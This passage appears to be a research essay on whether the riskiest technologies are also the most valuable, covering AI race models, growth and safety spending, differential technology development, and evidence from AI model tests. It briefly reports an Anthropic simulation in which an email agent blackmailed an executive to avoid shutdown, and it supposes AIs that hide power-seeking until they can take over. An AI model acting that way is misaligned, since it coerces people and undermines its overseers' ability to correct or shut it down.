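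More teams and more enmity between them usually make the race more dangerous. A higher μ makes it safer, because capability then matters more and cutting corners helps a team less. Surprisingly, ignorance is always safest, while which kind of knowledge is worse depends on the other parameters. These results suggest encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and favouring lines of research in which taking risks brings little advantage.

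The rule about numbers has an exception. When teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and the winner of a large field is seldom weak. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) supports the general point about cutting corners. In this later model, races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning.

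### Private prizes and shared benefits

The model doesn't show that a more beneficial technology causes a more dangerous race. The EA Forum wiki entry *AI race* describes the model as applying to any technology whose first developer gets a disproportionate share of the benefits, a condition about how the benefits are divided. Because the payoffs run from 0 for disaster to 1 for winning, the absolute size of the prize has no effect, and e measures how much of the prize the winner keeps from everyone else.

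Suppose five teams are racing, μ is 1 and nobody knows anyone's capability. A successful AI is worth 100 to the team that builds it and 50 to each of the others, and a disaster is worth 0. Enmity is then 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the technology is twice as good for everybody, the payoffs become 200 and 100, but enmity stays at 0.5 and the chance of disaster at 60 per cent. If only the winner's payoff doubles, enmity rises to 0.75 and the chance of disaster to 73 per cent. If the technology instead adds a benefit worth 50 to every team, such as a cure for cancer, the payoffs become 150 and 100, enmity falls to a third and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent.

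So racing connects risk with the benefit that the winner keeps, whereas V includes the benefits to everyone. The two will often go together, since a technology that could transform the world could also make its owner immensely powerful. A big prize may also attract more teams. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, going from two teams to five with an enmity of 0.5 raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60 per cent. But they take the number of teams as given, so it is an additional, though plausible, assumption that a bigger prize attracts more teams.

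### When higher stakes add no risk

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the winner has to launch its AI with whatever safety it has chosen, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, competitors can wait and learn. Two states each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in each period either may move up a level by chance. A state can wait, or it can deploy either a powerful version of the technology or a weaker, safer one. At level 3 it has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. The payoff is 0 for winning, −e for losing, where e is the level of enmity, and −1 for both states if there is a disaster. Enmity is always below 1, so each state would rather lose than share a disaster.

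Suppose both states are at level 2. If they wait until one of them masters the technology, each has an even chance of winning and so expects to lose e/2. Now suppose one of them considers deploying the safer version immediately. This has a probability p of ending the race, either by victory or by disaster, and a smaller probability d of causing a disaster. With probability p the state escapes the expected loss of e/2, but it takes on an expected loss of d. Deploying early is therefore worthwhile only if

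p × e > 2d.

If p is 50 per cent and d is 1 per cent, for example, a state has no reason to deploy the safer version early until enmity exceeds 0.04. Below that threshold, a rise in the stakes adds no risk. Stafford and colleagues find two other such cases. A state that is behind won't gamble, however much it hates losing, if the technology it already has is too weak to give it a real chance. And if even the safer version is dangerous enough, neither state deploys before mastery at any level of enmity they consider. In their model, more enmity sometimes leaves the risk unchanged but never lowers it.

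They compare the situation to the end of a footrace. Runners who are far behind give up, and runners who are level may not dare to cheat if they are likely to be caught. The danger comes from runners who are slightly behind, because they can still win, but only by cheating. A race can therefore become safer when the runner who is behind catches up.

In another result, with enmity at 0.3 and one state ahead, both states make all-out attempts throughout the race if each attempt has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing disaster. Between 17 and 20 per cent the laggard holds back, and above 20 per cent the leader waits too. Cutting the danger of each attempt from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make disaster more likely overall, because the states would no longer be afraid to make them. These figures assume that the states settle into the safest stable pattern of behaviour available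 to them, and real rivals might do worse.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) considers a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, the two rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is within a certain range.

### Whether fear of disaster slows a race

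In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find that when risk and benefit both rise, fear of the risk can outweigh desire for the benefit. In their model, two states either race towards superintelligence, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, or pause. If both think losing control would be bad enough, each has an interest in pausing. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less bad losing control has to seem.

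*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the severity of a catastrophe shared by everyone has no bearing on the decision to race. The disagreement is over whether one side's restraint makes anyone safer. If a rival is going to deploy an equally dangerous AI next month regardless, a state that holds back faces the same catastrophe without the chance of winning, so the catastrophe is no reason to hold back. Its severity does matter if holding back reduces the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials who believe their rivals won't stop might accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

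Timing may also matter. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two equally advanced firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety improves at a steady rate. Both firms pause if their AI is only slightly ahead of what is safe, but race if it is far ahead. This is because each increase in the gap adds less danger than the last, so firms that are far ahead gain less by slowing down a little.

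Gan tries to separate the effect of competing for the prize from the effect of each company bearing only part of the danger it creates. In an illustrative calculation, three racing companies get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common speed limit, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 per cent. Removing the contest alone closes more than 90 per cent of the gap between those probabilities, but its share falls to 65 per cent when averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed. Gan set the strength of the contest to make the companies race at the assumed speed, so these percentages are not measurements.

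Gan also considers what would happen if every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable. No company could get ahead, and each company's research would push the whole industry into danger, so they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies would publish late and withhold some findings. But in the ideal case, the AI at the end of the period is exactly as capable as the one the racing companies would have built, and the chance of a catastrophe along the way is about 4 per cent instead of 75.

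## What can weaken or reverse the link

The argument from power depends on safeguards failing to keep up with dangerous capabilities. But people may spend more on safety as they grow richer, and some technologies are themselves safeguards.

### How wealth can buy safety

Economic growth usually makes humanity safer in the long run, according to Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, even if every advance in technology is dangerous in itself. In their model, an imaginary planner decides how much a society spends on safety. Let A be the level of technology, which is also the most that people could consume if they took no precautions. Let x be the fraction of A that they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by paying for disease surveillance or banning processes that are profitable but risky. The *hazard rate*, roughly the chance of catastrophe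 per year, is

k × A^α × x^β,

where k, α and β are positive constants and β is greater than both α and 1. In the authors' illustration, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume all of the gain, the hazard doubles. If they keep their consumption the same and spend all of the gain on safety, x falls by half, x² falls to a quarter, and the hazard ends up at half its old level.

How much the planner spends depends on what extra consumption is worth. The value of a year of life at consumption C is (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), where γ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. With γ at 1.5, a typical estimate, this equals 2 − 2/√C. A year is then worth 1 at a consumption of 4 and 1.8 at a consumption of 100, and is always worth less than 2. Giving up a tenth of consumption lowers the year's value by about 5 per cent at a consumption of 4, but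 by only 0.6 per cent at 100. Richer people therefore lose more by dying, and giving up the same share of their consumption to avoid it takes away less of the value of their lives.

In this model, a poor society spends nothing on safety, so its hazard rises along with its technology. Once it is rich enough, it starts to spend on safety, and the hazard eventually falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have reasoned similarly about pollution. Trammell and Aschenbrenner start their simulation in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and assume that technology grows by 2 per cent a year. In their simulation, the hazard is now about 0.1 per cent a year and begins to fall around 2049. In the very long run, consumption grows by 0.8 per cent a year and the hazard shrinks by 0.4 per cent a year. Counting from 2024, humanity's chance of never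 destroying itself is about 65 per cent in the simulation.

People may now be rich enough to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to pay much to avoid it. This gives the time of perils an economic explanation, which Thorstad had complained was missing. Risk and wealth would rise together for a century or so, and then risk would fall as wealth kept growing.

The result depends on γ being above 1. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard doesn't fall fast enough and a catastrophe is eventually certain. But a γ above 1 also limits how good a year of life can be by the planner's standards, however wealthy people become. If technology could improve each person's life without limit, the planner would keep accepting too much danger for the sake of those improvements, and high potential and high risk would go together.

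### State risk and transition risk

Suppose humanity must pass through a hundred-year stage of technology with an existential risk of 0.2 per cent a year. Its chance of surviving the stage is about 82 per cent. If technology develops twice as fast, the stage lasts fifty years and the chance rises to 90 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that this holds generally in their model when survival is possible. Faster growth may raise the annual risk for a while, but it lowers cumulative risk because people spend less time at each dangerous level. The prospect of a better future also gives the model's planner a reason to be more careful now. In the simulation, a ten-year jump in technology today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

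In the model, stopping technological progress is fatal because any hazard that never falls will eventually kill everyone. In the paper's thought experiment, a disaster returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might then be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

This reasoning applies to *state risk*, which lasts as long as humanity stays in a given technological state, such as having large nuclear arsenals. *Transition risk* comes from moving to a new state, for example by switching on the first superintelligence. If ten inventions lie ahead and each has a 1 per cent chance of destroying humanity, the chance of surviving all ten is about 90 per cent, whether people make them over ten years or a thousand. People could improve their chance of survival only by stopping before the tenth invention.

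To allow for this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard by the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Without any safety policy, speed doesn't affect cumulative risk if ζ is 1. If ζ is higher, faster progress is more dangerous, because several inventions at once are riskier than the same inventions one after another. Once the planner is spending on safety, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the numbers above. The reason is that one safety programme can cover many experiments at once. This is true of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not of protective equipment, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula exaggerates the effect.

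Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Growth lowers risk in their model largely because it brings forward the day when regulation becomes severe. In the 2024 version, they call the effect of speed on transition risk ambiguous and say explicitly that they are not arguing against regulating dangerous technologies. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the revised paper, therefore goes too far in taking its conclusion to mean that societies should express caution by steering and not by braking.

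Delay can also be useful if people spend it on safety research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers an AI company whose computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, it devotes half of that power to making its AI more capable, and it faces the same 18 months of danger and 75 per cent chance of catastrophe as the companies in Gan's racing model. If it instead does only safety research for a year, its computing power quadruples. It can then develop the AI at the original pace with an eighth of its power instead of half, and put the rest into more safety research.

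Gan calculates that a plan like this leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, even if safety research is barely productive enough for the plan to work. Customers get nothing for the first two years and lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' service, but the AI they end up with is just as capable. Most of the danger in this example therefore comes from the order in which the company does things, not from the benefits themselves. But the figures rest on one forecasting group's judgements, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. If it provides less than 57 per cent of what Gan assumes, no plan can meet both the limit on monthly danger and a one-year limit on delay.

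### When growth is lopsided

Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as a single quantity, so growth in their model brings forward vaccines and engineered viruses equally. They also give an example in which growth speeds up the dangers but not the safeguards. The hazard at time t is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and dividing by (1 + t)² represents policies and safety tools that improve on their own schedule. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, humanity has about a 14 per cent chance of surviving forever. If A grows faster, as the 1.5th power of 1 + t, that chance is zero.

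Some people think faster economic growth could make AI more dangerous. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an EA Forum discussion of an earlier draft, a commenter cites Wei Dai's argument that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and gets less effort, so slower growth would leave more time to build it. The commenter also cites Yudkowsky's view that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI, and benefits more from extra computing power.

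The existence of a planner is just as big an assumption. Real governments compete, and the racing companies described in the previous section had no planner to restrain them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk as of 2020. They think this greatly understates the true sacrifice, because regulation also costs money and much other spending reduces existential risk incidentally. Still, they accept that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusion about growth. Goff, in *Scale and Existential Risk*, adds that their models are theoretical and not based on data.

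In a May 2026 lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Andrew Leigh is less optimistic about growth but doesn't recommend stopping it. He says that for most of history, economic development made life safer in the medium run because richer societies could afford sanitation, health systems and safer workplaces. Nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and advanced AI are different because the knowledge behind them also gives people new ways to do irreversible harm. If a society's extinction risk doubles along with its GDP, the national accounts greatly overstate how much it has gained.

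Leigh concludes that the opposition between growth and regulation is too crude, and that the mix of technologies growth produces is what matters. He wants governments to assess how each new technology affects the hazard rate, as well as employment and output. He also wants them to build up monitoring systems, scientific safeguards and international agreements as "survival capital", even when these add nothing to measured output. Politicians have little incentive to do this, because a successful safeguard produces no visible event they can take credit for. Leigh argues mostly from incentives and doesn't estimate how much growth raises or lowers the risk, so he doesn't refute Trammell and Aschenbrenner. But he gives reasons to doubt that real societies will behave like the planner in their model.

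### One risk against another

A technology can add one risk while removing others. According to Leigh, richer and more capable societies have already reduced the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes by detecting them better. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might reduce other risks much further, by designing vaccines within hours or spotting a terrorist's laboratory. Worlds where superintelligence is feasible could therefore have more risk from AI but less from everything else, so their total existential risk need not be higher.

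How much this helps depends on the order in which the dangers arrive. Leigh cites Ord's estimates of about 10 per cent for the risk from unaligned AI this century and about 3 per cent for engineered pandemics. Suppose humanity faces each danger once, and a superintelligence with the right goals would prevent any later pandemic. If AI comes first, the total risk is 10 per cent. If the pandemic danger comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total is 12.7 per cent. But if the wait lets researchers cut the risk from AI to 5 per cent, the total falls to 7.9 per cent. Waiting is safer whenever it brings the AI risk below about 7.2 per cent.

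Natural risks such as asteroids give hardly any reason to hurry AI development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the total natural extinction risk is less than one in 870,000 a year. If delaying AI lowered its risk by one percentage point, that reduction would justify more than 8,000 extra years of natural risk. The danger in a long delay comes from other inventions. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) supports delaying AI by a year even if those inventions continue, because AI probably carries the largest transition risk, but argues against waiting hundreds or thousands of years.

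Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives two examples of how the past might have gone better. If Europeans had invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages, they might have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas. If rockets had come well before nuclear weapons, people might have settled other planets before they could destroy this one. Sandberg also warns against expecting too much of superintelligence, since there may be dangers it can't handle or that it creates. Humans are superintelligent compared with most animals, but are still surprised by their own inventions.

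### Differential technology development

If the order matters, people can try to change it. *Differential technology development* means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. The idea goes back to Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, as Nielsen (2024) notes. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turn it into a principle for research funders and regulators, and suggest that they favour three kinds of technology:

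- Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself. Carbon capture reduces the emissions of a fossil-fuel power station, for example.
- Defensive technologies leave it as it is but reduce the harm it can do, as a vaccine would against an engineered virus.
- Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk. Solar power is the best example of success, since the price of a panel has fallen by about 20 per cent every time the total number shipped has doubled.

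Substitutes are the clearest challenge to the correlation, because they separate a benefit from the danger that used to come with it.

Sandberg, who also worked on the principle with Sandbrink, puts more hope in speeding up protection than in bans. Bans can work if the technology needs large, visible facilities or if hardly anyone wants it, but they tend to fail if people can develop it cheaply and in secret. The risk also grows with the number of groups that could act. If ten groups decide independently whether to pursue a harmful project, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it a good idea, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead. The same arithmetic helps protective projects. If ten funders decide independently, and each has only a 10 per cent chance of seeing the value of a new vaccine, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one pays for it.

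The main objection is that it is hard to sort technologies in advance. Hiram Maxim thought his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military use for it, and American engineers used it to design a stealth bomber. Sandberg replies that some cases are easier. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs before anyone had built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly. He concedes that prediction is least reliable for general-purpose technologies, which have many indirect effects. This is a serious limitation because general-purpose technologies such as AI may also be the most valuable.

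Recent proposals try to deal with this by comparing how much a technology helps attackers and defenders. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends spreading dual-use technologies widely if they favour defenders, and restricting them if they favour attackers and could cause a catastrophe. It places many uses of AI in the restricted group. Cures for engineered viruses take much longer to develop than the viruses take to spread, and the operators of power grids and water systems sometimes leave known software flaws unrepaired for years.

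*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) doubts that defence can be strong enough in every field that needs it. If there were ten kinds of weapon that could each destroy humanity, and people had a 95 per cent chance of finding an adequate defence against each, they would have only a 60 per cent chance of finding all ten defences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that work on defensive AI may also speed up offensive capabilities, and that the effects on the balance between offence and defence are hard to predict.

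*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that faster science helps defenders if they are large organisations, because these have the latest technology while small groups such as terrorists use older methods. If the lag is 20 years and science advances by 3 per cent a year, the large organisations are about 1.8 times as capable as the small groups, compared with 1.2 times if science advances by 1 per cent a year. AI could undo this advantage by giving small groups the latest methods. If it cut the lag to 10 years in the faster case, the ratio would fall from 1.8 to 1.3.

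Regulators can also wait for evidence instead of sorting everything in advance. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) analyses rules that limit how fast a technology can scale up and that change as people learn whether it is harmful. Going slowly also gives people time to develop remedies while the technology is still small enough for the remedies to work. This approach suits harms that show up at a small scale, but it would be much less useful against an AI that behaved well until it was powerful enough to take over.

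### Dangerous inventions of little value

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at policing individuals and governing itself globally. He counts the death of 15 per cent of the world's people as devastation, so such a disaster could fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

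A black ball may have no benefits. Making a nuclear bomb takes rare materials and expensive facilities, but Sandberg points out that there was no reason to be sure of this in advance. If people had found a way to start a chain reaction with household ingredients, they could have ended civilisation without gaining anything they much wanted. Worlds where easy bombs are possible would then have higher risk but not higher V.

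V might even be lower in worlds where bombs are easy to make. Bostrom considers putting everyone on Earth under constant surveillance, with each person wearing a device that records sound and video for computers to check. If humanity could survive in those worlds only under such surveillance, the riskiest worlds would also have worse futures for the survivors, and the correlation would be negative.

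Defenders of free and rapid innovation reply that how dangerous a technology is depends on what else people have invented. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could each make an engineered virus harmless. If inventing is like drawing balls from an urn, the urn might hold one black ball, which is deadly, and one white ball, which is its antidote. If the black ball kills immediately, people who draw one ball at a time have a 50 per cent chance of surviving, while people who draw both together are safe. Drawing faster can also help. If people could survive for five years with the black ball alone, drawing a ball every four years would save them, but drawing one every ten years would not if the black ball came first.

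The same defenders worry that a government able to watch everyone might become a permanent tyranny, and that regulators might hold back antidotes along with dangers. For instance, a ban on a cheaper way of enriching uranium would stop law-abiding power companies more reliably than it would stop North Korea. These are good objections to Bostrom's remedy, but the case for speed depends on every danger having an antidote that people can use in time. After a vaccine is invented, somebody still has to manufacture and distribute it, and faster invention doesn't necessarily speed that up.

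### Usefulness and competence

Sometimes danger makes a technology less useful, as in the earlier example of a careless superintelligence that often misunderstood what people wanted. Leigh describes a simulation by the AI company Anthropic in which a model working as a company's email agent threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless he cancelled plans to shut it down. Few companies would want to use such an agent. Safety can also make new uses possible. Fences protect factory workers from industrial robots, but as Sandberg observes, a driverless car would be of little use behind a fence. In cases like these, companies have a financial incentive to choose safer designs.

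Market demand doesn't encourage developers to make technology safer when customers can't see the danger or don't bear it. An AI that was secretly waiting for a chance to seize power might sell very well. Users may even resent safeguards. In the 1960s, the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with locks to prevent unauthorised use. Sandberg reports that military resentment delayed their adoption for years, and that officers may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

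Competence could make risk and value negatively correlated across societies. A society that notices problems early, keeps its agreements and corrects its mistakes should be more likely both to survive and to do something worthwhile with its survival. Leigh retells the story of the Norse settlers in Greenland, who kept relying on cattle and hay as the climate cooled, while the Inuit nearby did well by fishing and hunting. Better judgement would have made the Norse both safer and better off. Forethought's *Better Futures* distinguishes surviving from flourishing, but the same institutions may help with both.

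The following invented numbers show how this could offset the correlation that comes from technology. The four kinds of world are equally likely.

| World | V | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence feasible, competent society | 1,000 | 10% |
| Superintelligence feasible, incompetent society | 200 | 40% |
| Superintelligence not feasible, competent society | 100 | 1% |
| Superintelligence not feasible, incompetent society | 50 | 4% |

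If superintelligence is feasible, both risk and V are higher for either kind of society. Yet the average future that a catastrophe destroys would have been worth about 333, slightly less than the average V of about 338 across all four worlds. Catastrophes are concentrated in incompetent societies, which would have wasted much of their potential anyway, and this almost cancels the link that superintelligence creates between risk and V.

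However, societies that are good at surviving don't always make the future better. The strong world government in *Beyond Existential Risk*, for example, prevented bioterrorism but made the future less valuable. If many of the safest societies were like that, the correlation between risk and V would be positive again, for reasons unrelated to the benefits of technology.

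## Evidence from past technologies and AI systems

Invented numbers can show how technology and competence might offset each other, but not what happens in practice. There is some real evidence on how danger and benefit go together, mostly from statistics on technologies in use for decades and from tests of AI models.

### Deaths per hour and dollars of benefit

The engineer Chauncey Starr (1969), in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, tried to work out how much danger a society accepts in return for a technology's benefits. He measured danger in deaths per hour of exposure, so he could compare an hour of skiing with an hour in a car. He measured benefit in dollars. For activities people choose, such as hunting or flying a private plane, he used what a typical participant spent on them. For technologies people can hardly avoid, such as electric power, he estimated how much they added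 to a person's income.

When Chauncey Starr plotted risk against benefit, the risk people accepted seemed to rise with roughly the third power of the benefit. By that relation, people would accept a technology eight times as deadly if it were twice as beneficial. Starr reported that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones. If the third-power relation were real, it would be good evidence that the most beneficial technologies tend to be the most dangerous.

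Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with Starr's own data and got very different curves.

| Data | Accepted risk rises with the benefit to the power of | Effect of doubling the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Starr's original relation | 3 | 8 times the risk |
| Voluntary activities, refitted | 1.8 | 3.5 times the risk |
| Involuntary activities, refitted | about 6 | 64 times the risk |
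| Miners' extra pay for danger | about 1 | twice the risk |

The figure for involuntary activities is based on only three points: cars, commercial aviation and electric power. Starr plotted a fourth point for natural hazards, but these have no benefit, so he placed it arbitrarily on the benefit axis.

Part of Starr's evidence was that miners' accident rates rose with roughly the third power of their hourly wages. But wages pay for work as well as danger, and including the pay for work makes risk seem to rise more steeply with reward. If the basic wage is $2.00 an hour, and miners earn $2.50 in a risky pit and $3.00 in one that is twice as risky, the total wage rises by only 20 per cent while the risk doubles. The extra pay for danger also doubles, from 50 cents to a dollar, so the risk is proportional to the reward for taking it. Otway and Cohen found a roughly proportional relationship when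 they subtracted $2.00 an hour, the average pay for basic services in coal mining in 1967. They also noticed that large coal mines generally paid more than small ones but had fewer accidents.

The estimates of benefit are just as shaky. Starr valued electric power at about $1,000 per person by considering how much smaller the economy might be without it. Otway and Cohen show that he could equally well have used the output of the utility companies and got about $100. They don't insist on the lower figure, but if acceptable risk rises with the third power of benefit, a tenfold change in the benefit changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, which is as large as the gap Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary risks.

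A single number also can't describe that gap, because the refitted curves have different slopes. Risk rises with benefit to the power of 1.8 on one curve and 6 on the other, so the gap shrinks by a factor of about 18 each time the benefit doubles, until the curves cross. Otway and Cohen conclude that there is unlikely to be a simple mathematical relation between risk and benefit. They add that Starr stated his results with proper caveats, but people who cited him often left them out.

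### Why tolerated risks are a poor guide

Even if Starr's curve were solid, it would describe only the technologies that people tolerate, which are not a representative sample of all possible technologies. Suppose half of all possible technologies are very beneficial and half are only slightly beneficial, and half of each group are dangerous. Danger and benefit are then uncorrelated. If people reject every dangerous technology that is only slightly beneficial, their choices alone create a correlation among the technologies still in use, because half of the very beneficial ones are dangerous and none of the slightly beneficial ones are.

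People can make such choices well only if they survive their mistakes. Starr wrote that society had arrived at acceptable balances of benefit and cost "by trial, error and subsequent corrective steps". This reasonably describes how cars and aeroplanes became safer. Trial and error cannot work for an existential catastrophe, because nobody could take the corrective steps afterwards.

Very different dangers can also have the same expected number of deaths per hour. Suppose one technology is certain to kill 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people every year, and another has a one-in-a-million chance every year of killing everyone. Each gives a person the same chance of dying, but only the second threatens humanity's future.

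Disasters that have never happened don't appear in accident records. Starr judged that, for American society as a whole, the risk from the Vietnam War was not very different from the ordinary risk of dying from disease. That comparison includes the soldiers who died but not the chance that the war might have led to a nuclear one, which is the main concern for someone interested in existential risk.

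### Dangerous knowledge and general ability

Studying AI models avoids some of these problems, because researchers can give many models the same tests and can look for dangerous abilities before anyone is hurt. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and medicine, and combined each model's scores into one score for general capability. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the models' test results.

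Ren and colleagues then compared the models' general capability with their scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test of knowledge that could help someone misuse biology or chemistry or attack computers. They used a *rank correlation*, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The correlation between general capability and dangerous knowledge was 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for hacking. (Ren and colleagues report these figures as negative because they give models higher safety scores for knowing less.) For comparison, they cite a correlation of about 0.82 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, the two main American college admission tests.

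These correlations are strong, but the models ranged from tiny ones to some of the strongest that anyone could download in early 2024. In a school with pupils aged 6 to 18, those who know the most history will usually know the most chemistry too, because they are older. That doesn't mean nobody could teach history without chemistry. Similarly, the correlations show what happened when companies trained larger models on more text, but not whether they could have made equally capable models that knew less about weapons.

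Ren and colleagues also measured models' resistance to three collections of *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its developer's rules. The correlation between general capability and resistance ranged from −0.28 to −0.43. The more capable models knew more dangerous facts and were, if anything, slightly easier to misuse. With so few models, correlations this weak may be partly due to chance, but they give no sign that resistance improved automatically as models became more capable.

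Chat models of 2024 are far behind those of 2026, and more recent results come from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. The Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. No model could complete any of the Institute's expert tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them. The Institute does not report a correlation with general capability, but general capability also rose quickly over this period, so the pattern that Ren and colleagues found seems to have continued.

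### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at hacking. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these abilities, which they describe as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

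The change was sudden. Carlini and colleagues had asked Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, that model succeeded 181 times. Only a month before the announcement, they had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Until Mythos Preview, then, general progress had helped programmers without helping attackers much.

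The same improvements made Mythos Preview better at repairing software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme in which companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run. They compare the model to *fuzzers*, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. People once worried that fuzzers would help attackers find flaws. Fuzzers did help attackers, but they are now an important tool for keeping software safe. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release such models carelessly.

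The comparison with fuzzers is encouraging, but finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. When Anthropic announced the model, software maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws it had found. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partner organisations had used it to find more than 10,000 serious ones. If maintainers repair them all, the world's software will be much safer. Until then, anyone with a similar model can look for the same flaws.

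Anthropic has a commercial interest in people believing that its models are powerful, so outside evidence matters. The research group Epoch AI combined results from about fifteen hacking tests into an index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. Most of the tests measure how well a model exploits a flaw, so they show a real jump in that ability.

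The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million of free use of Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in the software library curl, which other AI tools had already searched.

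If Epoch AI is right, the model's clearest improvement was in exploiting flaws, an ability that attackers need more than defenders do. Defenders benefit too, since a model that can exploit a flaw can also confirm that the flaw is real, which saves people from investigating false alarms. Even so, Epoch AI's findings suggest that this model did not add equally to attack and defence. The "seven months ahead" figure does not show that hacking ability improved faster than general ability, because the index compares models with a trend over time, and the model's general ability may have jumped too.

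Anthropic responded by controlling who could use the model. By October 2026, it was offering qualifying security professionals three levels of access to its most capable models, with fewer of the filters that block hacking requests. The dangerous ability remains in the model, but most of the people who might misuse it can't use it. This approach keeps much of the benefit for now, but it depends on nobody stealing the model and on other developers being equally careful. Anthropic predicted in April that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely.

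### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can instead try to prevent a model from ever acquiring the dangerous ability. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tested this for knowledge of biological threats. They removed documents on the subject from the training text, trained several language models from scratch on the rest, and compared them with models trained on all of it. The filtered models did much worse on tests of that knowledge and just as well on unrelated tests.

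Anyone who can download a model can train it further, and this often removes safeguards that its developers added at the end of training. To test whether their filtering would withstand this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on up to 300 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as well as models with the usual kinds of safeguard. So developers can weaken the correlation that Ren and colleagues measured, by making a generally capable model that at least partly lacks knowledge of a dangerous subject.

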